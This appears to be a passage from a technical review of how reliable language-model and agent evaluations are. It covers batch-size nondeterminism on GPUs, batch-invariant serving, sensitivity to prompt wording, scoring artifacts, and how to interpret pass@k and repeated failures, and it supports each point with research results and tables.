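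A model's scores for the next token come from many such sums, often with thousands of terms, so differences can arise in many places. In a demonstration, Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order of addition depends on how a server divides work among the cores of a graphics chip (GPU), which compute at the same time. With a large batch of requests, each core can calculate complete sums for its own share of the batch. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, calculate them on several cores and then add the subtotals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. Because the batch size changes with traffic, two identical requests sent a minute apart can get slightly different scores.

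Small differences in the computed probabilities usually have no visible effect, because one token is far ahead of the rest. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because at temperature zero the model writes the likeliest token, however small its lead. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the same model answered the same question under two computing set-ups. In one, the likeliest next token was "know", at 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

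Once the texts differ, they rarely converge again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to a small Llama model one at a time and then in batches of varying size. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after a first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

Thinking Machines measured the overall effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, and the experiment did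 not measure whether any later differences made an answer wrong.

### Thread timing or batch size

A common explanation, given by Yuan and colleagues, is that outputs differ because of the timing of parallel computation. A GPU runs thousands of threads, or small streams of calculation, at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish.

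Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines essay, quotes their description and argues that it misses the main cause. Some GPU programs add numbers in the order in which threads finish, but the ones that compute a model's next token almost always combine subtotals in a fixed order. He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. A server that received the same batch of requests would therefore produce the same outputs. Individual users see variation because the other requests in the batch keep changing.

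Handling one request at a time on a private server would make outputs repeatable if batch size is responsible for the variation, but not if thread timing is. Gond and colleagues agree with He that batch size is responsible, and say that switching off variable batches would make outputs repeatable but severely reduce speed.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments cannot settle the question, because they changed the batch size and the hardware, which would alter the order of addition under either explanation. The evidence for batch size is better. Besides the repeated multiplication, Thinking Machines sent the Feynman request another 1,000 times using software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

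### Which tokens are vulnerable

The temperature formula shows why near-ties matter. At a temperature of 1, a small change d in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. A change of 0.1 in the score moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Beyond Reproducibility* by measuring token probabilities directly instead of comparing finished texts. They ran four models on four types of chip, 50 times per setting, with randomly chosen requests in the same batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The changes were about the same size across all the models and chips, and across versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

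If that holds more widely, some models give less repeatable answers because they have more close choices between tokens or write longer texts, rather than because their arithmetic is noisier. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating a model's vulnerability from the token probabilities in a single run. This would take much less computation than repeating every request, but they have not tested how well it works. It is also unclear which batch sizes change outputs most. Fu and colleagues found larger changes in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues, using several GPUs together instead of one, found the opposite.

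Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, counted how often a change of batch size leads to a different token. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero, and batches of 4, 8 and 16. The second column of the table gives the number of bits that each format uses for a number's digits:

| Number format | Bits for digits | First token differs | Different tokens by the 20th |
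|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 10 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | 23 | 0% | 0% |

Khatri also studied probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal state, which some developers use to monitor models for misuse. The probes in this study did simpler tasks, such as recognising spam. A probe's classifications of two runs differed in at most 0.15% of cases when the runs had produced the same tokens, compared with 12.9% by the 20th token when the tokens had diverged. Rounding by itself had almost no effect on the classifications, which changed mostly because the text differed.

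### The effect on accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested whether different texts lead to different scores. They gave mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero. Each model ran under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the models:

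| Model | Benchmark | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Unlike the Qwen model, the DeepSeek model writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the typical spread in answer length was about 9,200 tokens for the DeepSeek model and 210 for the Qwen model. Rounding has more chances to change a token when the reasoning is long, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models.

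The nine-point figure needs some caution because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If a model had a 50% probability of solving each one, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points from chance alone. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the DeepSeek model's score varied by only about one point, even though the text of more than 90% of its answers diverged between set-ups. Many of the diverging texts probably reached the same result, and gains on some problems cancelled losses on others.

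Agents write long outputs and act on them, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge. This is consistent with the results of Bjarnason and colleagues, whose coding agents varied about as much at temperature zero as at their usual settings.

### Making outputs repeatable

One solution is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which Thinking Machines calls batch invariance. Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation in a model that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). Standard attention software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 or into a different number of pieces, depending on how many cores need work. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232.

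The fixed order is often not the fastest. In a Thinking Machines test with a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving the attention step cut the latter to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for running models on servers, adopted the method. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when using it.

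The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable answers, because all requests in a batch go through the same operations. In one test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch slowed to about 415 tokens per second.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens normally and then checks them. After a set number of tokens, such as 64, the server runs the model over them again in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. This is much faster than the original generation because the model can process existing tokens all at once. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. The server also replaces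 the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because small differences in them could affect later tokens.

In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the normal speed. Even when every request needed repeatable output, the server had to recompute at most 11% of the tokens. These tests used a single small model and mostly short answers, so the overhead for an agent that writes many thousands of tokens is less certain.

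Another option is higher precision, which makes rounding errors so small that they seldom affect the choice of token, even though the order of addition can still change. When Yuan and colleagues used float32, only 2.2% of the DeepSeek model's MATH500 answers diverged, even between different types of GPU. Float32 needs about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. This takes 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Batch invariance guarantees identical outputs, but only on one combination of hardware and software, because a different GPU may still add numbers in a different order.

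### What a random seed fixes

Above temperature zero, the software chooses tokens using random numbers from a generator. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Fixing the seed therefore repeats the random numbers, but the token probabilities can still change. The agent in the earlier example opens a settings file with a probability of 60% and a test file otherwise. If the next random number between 0 and 1 is 0.595, it opens the settings file. If a different batch size lowers that probability to 59%, the same random number leads it to open the test file. At temperature zero, the software uses no random numbers to choose tokens, so the seed has no effect.

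PyTorch, a library that many models run on, has a deterministic mode, but it only ensures that the same batch gives the same result each time. Khatri used this mode for every run, and the outputs still changed with the batch size.

Commercial services offer even weaker guarantees of repeatable output. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, now marks the seed setting as deprecated and notes that "Determinism is not guaranteed". For agents, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed also cannot stop a web page from changing or a database request from timing out. To replay an agent's run exactly, a developer also has to record what the tools returned and feed the same results back.

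Exact repeatability matters less for an average score. The variance between pass-or-fail runs depends only on the success probability. If sampling already makes the result random, serving nondeterminism can therefore add to the variance only by changing that probability. Yuan and colleagues argue that sampled evaluations in bfloat16 may need substantially more runs than those in higher precision, but their evidence is mixed. When they averaged 64 runs on AIME at a temperature of 0.7, the DeepSeek model's score varied less across set-ups in bfloat16 (0.4 points) than in float32 (0.7 points). They attribute this exception to the small number of problems.

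### Reasoning models without a temperature setting

Users cannot choose a temperature for many newer models. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, says in its documentation that Anthropic removed the setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.

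The published reasons are brief. The technology blog AI Beat (2026) reports that Anthropic considers settings like temperature a poor way to control a model's output and prompting more reliable. The developer blog *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Another reason could be that a temperature of zero can make a model perform worse, as it did for DeepSWE-preview on coding tasks.

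Without a temperature setting, an outside evaluator cannot switch off sampling to see how much variation remains. Repeating identical requests still measures the combined effect of sampling and serving, which is enough for a repeat baseline. But evaluators should check that a model uses the temperature they request. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic's interface rejects requests that set a temperature, while OpenRouter ignores the setting and runs the request anyway, so someone who requests temperature zero through OpenRouter could wrongly conclude that sampling is off.

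### Repeatable, correct and stable

Repeatable outputs help with debugging and audits because a developer can replay a failure exactly. But a repeatable agent is not necessarily reliable. An agent is repeatable if identical inputs give identical outputs, correct if its outputs are right, and stable if small changes that should not matter, such as an equivalent wording, leave the result the same. An agent that makes the same mistake every time, however the user phrases the request, is repeatable and stable but not correct. The Feynman texts were not repeatable, but both versions were correct at the point where they first diverged.

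Suppose an agent runs on a perfectly repeatable server, and a user can ask it to file an expense claim in ten equivalent ways. Under five wordings it files the claim correctly, and under the other five it enters the wrong month. An evaluator who repeats one wording 1,000 times will get the same result every time, so the measured success rate will be either 100% or 0%, with a standard deviation of zero. But two people who pick different wordings at random will get the same result only 44% of the time. If the same wordings succeeded and failed before the server was made repeatable, the change did not make the agent any less sensitive to wording.

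Removing randomness can even create wording sensitivity. Suppose that on another task, with sampling switched on, the agent has a 50% chance of success under each of the ten wordings. With the temperature at zero on a repeatable server, each wording always gives the same result. If six succeed and four fail, the variance looks like this:

| Setting | Variance between runs | Variance between wordings |
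|---|---|---|
| Sampling on | 0.25 | 0 |
| Temperature zero, repeatable server | 0 | 0.24 |

The agent now succeeds on six of the ten wordings, but a user with one of the other four can no longer solve the task by trying the same wording again.

A user can repeat a request word for word and the model may still receive a different input, because the scaffold can add text that varies between runs, such as the date, notes from earlier conversations or the latest search results. If the agent is sensitive to small changes in its input, any of these differences can affect what it does, even on a server that always returns the same output for the same input.

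## Sensitivity to how a request is worded

People who want the same result usually word their requests differently. If an agent succeeds with one phrasing and fails with another, a user's chance of success depends on wording that should not matter. To measure this effect, an evaluator first has to decide which wordings count as the same request.

### When two wordings are equivalent

Two wordings of a request are equivalent if they ask for the same result. For questions with a known answer, Romanou and colleagues treat a change as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. This rule depends on what the person wants, not on how the text is split into tokens. For example, someone who asks for the "captial" of France still wants the answer "Paris", even though the misspelt word may be split into very different tokens.

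A typo doesn't change the meaning of a request unless it alters something the answer depends on. For example, "Transfr $500" still means "Transfer $500", but dropping a zero to get "Transfer $50" changes the amount. Romanou and colleagues keep typos out of equations for this reason. They also had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to damage the meaning: typos, missing small words, merged words and split words. It found that only five had lost crucial information, for example because a change had broken up the phrase "greater than". On a smaller sample, GPT-5 and human experts agreed 94% of the time.

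Typos in code are harder to classify. On HumanEval, a benchmark in which models complete short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%. Models copied the errors into their own code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran. The meaning check did not cover HumanEval. Its prompts contain the start of the program, so a broken variable name changes the code the model has to complete, and many of the altered prompts were probably not equivalent to the originals.

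The order of a list matters only if it carries information. Swapping the items in "book a flight and a hotel" doesn't change the request, but swapping them in "back up the files and delete them" does. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, uses a stricter rule: it treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as small changes to one grading prompt, but a prompt with reordered criteria as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. That makes sense when checking a single fixed prompt, but a user who lists the same criteria in a different order would still expect the same grade.

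Swapping in a synonym can narrow a request without anyone noticing. "Email all employees" may leave out contractors whom "email all staff" would include. An agent that sends fewer emails in response has followed the instruction correctly, so the difference is not evidence that the agent is sensitive to wording.

Whether two wordings are equivalent is hardest to judge when the request does not define what counts as a correct answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), describes a prompt that asks what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is asking for. The expected answer is "other location", a category label that nobody could guess without seeing the list of categories. Sadrieh removed such prompts because every model would fail on them, making models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

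### Ambiguous requests

An ambiguous request has at least two readings, and each reading is a different task. If a user with two meetings on Friday asks an agent to "cancel my Friday meeting", one run may cancel the morning meeting and another the afternoon one. Both runs follow the instruction. Making the agent less sensitive to wording would not help, because the request lacks the information the agent needs to choose. The user has to supply that information, either in the request or when the agent asks.

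*AM-Bench* (2026) measured how agents perform when parts of a request are missing or ambiguous. When goals were unclear, the task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some runs stopped to ask for information. When constraints were unclear, the completion rate barely fell, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. When constraints were missing altogether, every completed run broke them, though the agents can't fairly be blamed for breaking rules they had never seen. Completion rates alone would not have revealed these violations.

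Repeating an ambiguous request often doesn't reveal the ambiguity. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and collected ten programs for each. On 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks from MBPP, a set of small programming problems, all ten programs behaved identically. They reflected the same reading of the task, which could be the wrong one. Finding the other readings requires a person, or at least a separate check of the instructions.

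Vague instructions can also increase wording sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which gave no instructions, with ten that stated the task and the possible answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points between prompts. With full instructions, it averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But on AG News, a benchmark that involves sorting news stories by topic, full instructions lowered the scores and increased the variation. Clear instructions are therefore worth trying first, but they do not always reduce wording sensitivity.

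### Why repeating a request does not help

The wording of a request affects the token probabilities in the same way in every run, even though the software draws new tokens each time. Suppose an agent finds the right file in 90% of runs when the user asks for an "invoice" and in 30% when the user asks for a "bill". More runs with "bill" only make the 30% estimate more precise, but users who choose between the two words at random would succeed 60% of the time.

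*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) shows this pattern in systems that decide whether to look up documents before they answer. Two models answered all the questions three times at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy fell in every run when people had rewritten the questions, and scores varied little between runs compared with that drop.

Users who phrase requests alike also tend to fail together. If five users each choose between "invoice" and "bill" at random, the chance that all five fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If all five use the same randomly chosen word, the chance is about 8%, even though each user still has a 60% chance of success. Users can end up with the same wording because colleagues share a prompt, a company builds one template into its product, or they have a dialect or first language in common. Because of this last cause, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues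 (2026) treat wording sensitivity as a question of fairness as well as reliability in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

### Early evidence from formats and paraphrases

Concern about wording grew after two large studies. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts, using a grammar that defines which formats are equivalent. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" can become "PASSAGE – … ANSWER – …", but the words have to stay the same, which rules out almost any change of meaning.

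"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested 53 tasks with ten random prompt formats each and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. The gap grows with the number of formats tested, so it does not describe what a typical user would experience. The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time.

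In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on them. The main experiment covered 25 of the tasks, with about 200 paraphrases for each. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and human checkers accepted 90% of them for one benchmark and 84% for another. The choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

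Even replacing a word with a near-synonym can change accuracy substantially. In instructions to write a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Replacing "word" with "term" in a similar instruction reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 96% to 58%. Mizrahi and colleagues picked these pairs to illustrate large differences, so they are not typical, but they show that whether a wording helps or hurts depends on the model.

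### How much newer models lose

The October 2026 version of Romanou and colleagues' benchmark, Brittlebench, tests newer models with a wider range of prompt changes. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Padding adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase, and paraphrasing rewrites the question.

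The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
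| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, but the changes were severe. The typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error, a far higher rate than in ordinary typing. Other changes did little harm. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points.

Ordinary paraphrases had little effect on average, except on GPT-5, where the 95% confidence interval for the effect is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised style may have made some questions easier for the tested models.

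Reasoning helped only a little. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three of the most harmful word-level changes fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure does not cover the two commercial models. It includes every swap between two models with similar scores, and rerunning the original questions could have produced some of those swaps.

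Romanou and colleagues also estimate that these changes account for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers are right. The share of this variance is roughly half for most of the open-weight models and just over a quarter for the commercial ones.

Romanou and colleagues call this share an upper bound because the models answered each version of each question only once, so any variation between identical requests counts towards it. They assume this variation is small because the models ran almost deterministically, but even a temperature of zero does not guarantee that.

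The bound also applies only to the changes tested. Milder typos would probably give a smaller share, and a set of the most harmful changes would probably give a larger one.

### Is strict scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. A simple grader may look for an exact string such as "B". If a new prompt leads the model to write out the correct option instead of its letter, the grader marks a right answer as wrong. Other graders compare the probabilities the model gives to the available options instead of having it write an answer. Those probabilities can shift with the format of the prompt even if the answer the model would write stays the same.

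Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared strict scoring with a language-model judge that was given the correct answer and checked whether the response matched it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points with strict scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates was 0.30 with strict scoring and 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means the same order every time.

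Graders that are not language models can be fair too. On mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as a language model judge's. Such a judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions, a problem that *JudgeSense* (2026) aims to measure.

Other studies partly support the objection. Sclar and colleagues found even larger gaps when they required an exact match, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on many of their tasks. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, a program read the answer from a tag that the model had to write. When the prompt contained solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7%, about half the score expected from guessing randomly among four or five options. Many of its responses probably contained no answer that the program could read. Such responses are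 failures for software that depends on the tag, but they do not show that the model chose the wrong option.

Scoring can also hide sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh found smaller differences between templates when scoring depended only on which of the given options had the highest probability under the model. The correct option can stay slightly ahead even when the answer the model would write changes. However, Sadrieh's main measure was the overlap between the written answer and a reference text, which can penalise a correct answer for using different words. It is therefore unclear from the thesis how much of the extra variation in scores for written answers came from wrong answers.

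The best evidence against dismissing sensitivity to wording entirely comes from Hua and colleagues' own data. They had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 answers received the same verdict on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of stability. On the other 27%, the verdict differed for at least one template. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that figure was 48%. Strict scoring cannot explain these differences, since people graded the answers, but some may come from sampling randomness rather than wording because the model answered only once per template.

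### Stable averages and changing answers

A new wording can leave the average score unchanged if it corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, as in the four-task example. Faghih and colleagues found many such offsetting changes when they tested 13 models on four benchmarks. To avoid strict scoring, they had four language models judge the factual answers and treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same.

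Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five points of accuracy on the original questions. Results on individual questions were less stable, as these results from two mathematics benchmarks show. The usual result for a question is the most common one across all its wordings.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy, usual result vs original (points) | Usual result differs from original | Both right and wrong answers |
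|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 0.0 | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −0.1 | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | −2.4 | 17.7% | 47.6% |

For GPT-4o, the gains and losses were exactly equal. The usual result was right on about 5% of questions where the original wording had failed, and wrong on another 5% where the original wording had succeeded.

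The last column probably overstates the effect, because a single bad paraphrase can produce a conflict. Human checkers agreed with 92.4% of the automatic decisions on GSM8K paraphrases. If the other 7.6% were not equivalent and were spread randomly, nearly half of all questions would have at least one such paraphrase among their eight, though many of these paraphrases would still have the same answer as the original. The middle column is less affected, since a few bad paraphrases rarely change the most common result. When Faghih and colleagues required a second model to approve each paraphrase, the figure for GPT-4.1 fell from 3.1% to between 2.0% and 2.7%, depending on the second model. They did not repeat identical requests, so even these lower figures are an upper limit on the effect of wording.

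*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, reports no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts, with four runs of each. This suggests that paraphrasing does not always shift average behaviour, though changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

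### Global and local variance

Sadrieh measures the two effects separately. Global variance is the variance of the templates' average scores, and it shows whether some templates are better than others overall. Local variance measures how much the result on a single question changes between templates. It is the variance of each question's scores across templates, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a test has ten questions. Template 1 leads to correct answers on questions 1 to 6, and template 2 on questions 4 to 7. The averages are 60% and 40%, a global gap of 20 points. But the result changes on four questions (1, 2, 3 and 7), so the average gap on a single question is 40 points. Sadrieh defines the interaction fraction as the part of the local gap that a general difference between templates cannot explain:

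interaction fraction = 1 − global gap / local gap

Here it is 1 − 20/40, or 50%. It would be 0% if every question solved with template 2 were also solved with template 1, and 100% if the two templates had the same average but different sets of solved questions.

Across 11 test datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, comparing only the best and worst templates would miss an average of 54% of the sensitivity on single questions. This share ranged from about 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost everything, to more than 70% on two other datasets. Some of the high values may come from weak models. A model that is almost guessing between two options can easily switch answers when the wording changes, and these switches largely cancel out in the averages. The share was lower in the larger model of each family, falling from 66% to 41% for Qwen3.

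A question that a model gets wrong under every template has a local variance of zero, so a model that got every question wrong would look perfectly robust. Sadrieh therefore also calculates local variance over only the solvable questions, those that the model answers correctly under at least one template. In the example, the model answers four questions correctly under some templates but not others, and each has a variance of 0.25. The average variance is 0.10 over all ten questions and 0.14 over the seven solvable ones.

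Because of this restriction, the local variance can fall when a model gets worse. For example, if further training makes a model fail on question 7 under both templates, the question no longer counts as solvable, and the local variance falls from 0.14 to 0.125. Reports should therefore give accuracy alongside this measure.

Training a model to answer consistently across wordings can make it consistently wrong on some questions. Sadrieh trained models on several wordings of each example and, when different wordings would have moved a parameter in opposite directions, kept only the updates in the dominant direction. This roughly halved the local variance on solvable questions in the two smallest models. Sadrieh also examined six questions on which a conventionally trained model had been especially inconsistent. With the new method, the model gave the same answer under every template on four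 of them, but on one of those four the answer was wrong.

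## Telling a capability limit from an unlucky or badly worded attempt

When people say that an agent "can't do" a task, they may mean that it fails on most runs, that it has failed on all of many runs, or that it would fail under any reasonable wording, set of tools and effort setting (how much the model may reason before it acts). Only the last is a capability limit. An agent that fails on 80% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, which may be good enough if someone can check the results. Even after a hundred failures in a row, an agent may succeed if the user rephrases the request or gives it a better tool.

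Researchers often sort tasks by success probability alone. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how further training changes what a model can solve, counts a problem as out of reach if the model has at most a 40% chance of solving it even once in 256 runs, which corresponds to a success probability below about 0.2% per run. It counts problems between 0.2% and 10% as rare but recoverable. These cut-offs are conventions, and they describe a model under one prompt and one sampling setting. Success also depends on the scaffold. An evaluator who had tested Devstral-2 only in the weaker of Bjarnason and colleagues' two scaffolds could easily have blamed the model for the extra failures.

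### Two agents that both score 50%

An agent that scores 50% might solve half of the tasks every time, or every task half of the time. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, use this pair to show how much an average leaves out:

| | Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | Has a 50% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on one run | 50% | 50% |
| Solved at least once in five runs | 50% | 97% |
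| Solved on all five runs | 50% | 3% |

A company can divide recurring tasks between the steady agent and its staff by trying the agent once on each task. The tasks it completes will need little checking afterward, and retrying the ones it fails wastes money. The erratic agent's work always needs checking, but if checking is cheap, the agent can attempt every task. With up to five attempts per task, it will finish about 97 out of 100, leaving about three for the staff. If every task is new and nobody can check the results, the two agents are equally useful, because half of each agent's results will be wrong and nobody will know which.

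Real models fall between these extremes. Dragoi and colleagues measure a model's position between them with Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the success probability is at least τ. On a set of integration problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average success rate of 49.7%. It succeeded at least 80% of the time on 39.7% of the problems and at least 20% of the time on 55.7%. Only 16% of the problems fell between those two levels, so the model was closer to the steady agent. Two further-trained versions had almost the same average, 59.7% and 58.6%, but the one with the lower average reached the 80% level on more problems (56.3% against 48.7%). That makes it the better choice for work that nobody will check.

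Many measures of consistency score steady failure as highly as steady success. If an agent succeeds with probability p, two runs both pass or both fail with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 96% when p is 2% and 82% when p is 90%, so an agent that improves from 2% to 90% appears to become less consistent. The intraclass correlation has the same weakness, and so does Sadrieh's local variance unless it leaves out the questions the model never answers correctly. Pass^k and Cover@τ avoid the problem because they count only successes.

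### What a series of failures shows

Suppose an agent fails on all n runs of a task. If its success probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success probability that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the success probability were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a success.

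| Runs, all failures | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Three failed attempts at a task are weak evidence that an agent can't do it. Even ten can mislead an evaluator who searches a whole benchmark for tasks the agent never solved. If an agent tried each of 500 tasks ten times, with a 26% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all ten attempts on about 25 of them by bad luck alone.

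The bound also applies only to the wording and setting tested. On task C in the earlier four-task example, a thousand failures under the bad wording would show that that wording's success probability is below 0.3%, but would be no evidence about the good wording. Using many wordings helps only partly. If 300 runs each use a different, randomly chosen wording and all fail, the average success probability across wordings is probably below 1%, but one wording in 200 might still work every time.

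### Why pass@k keeps rising

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted the problems they solved at least once:

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
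| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many tasks improves much more slowly, because the tasks that remain unsolved are the hardest ones. Take four invented tasks with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

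| Runs per task | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@k | 2.8% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

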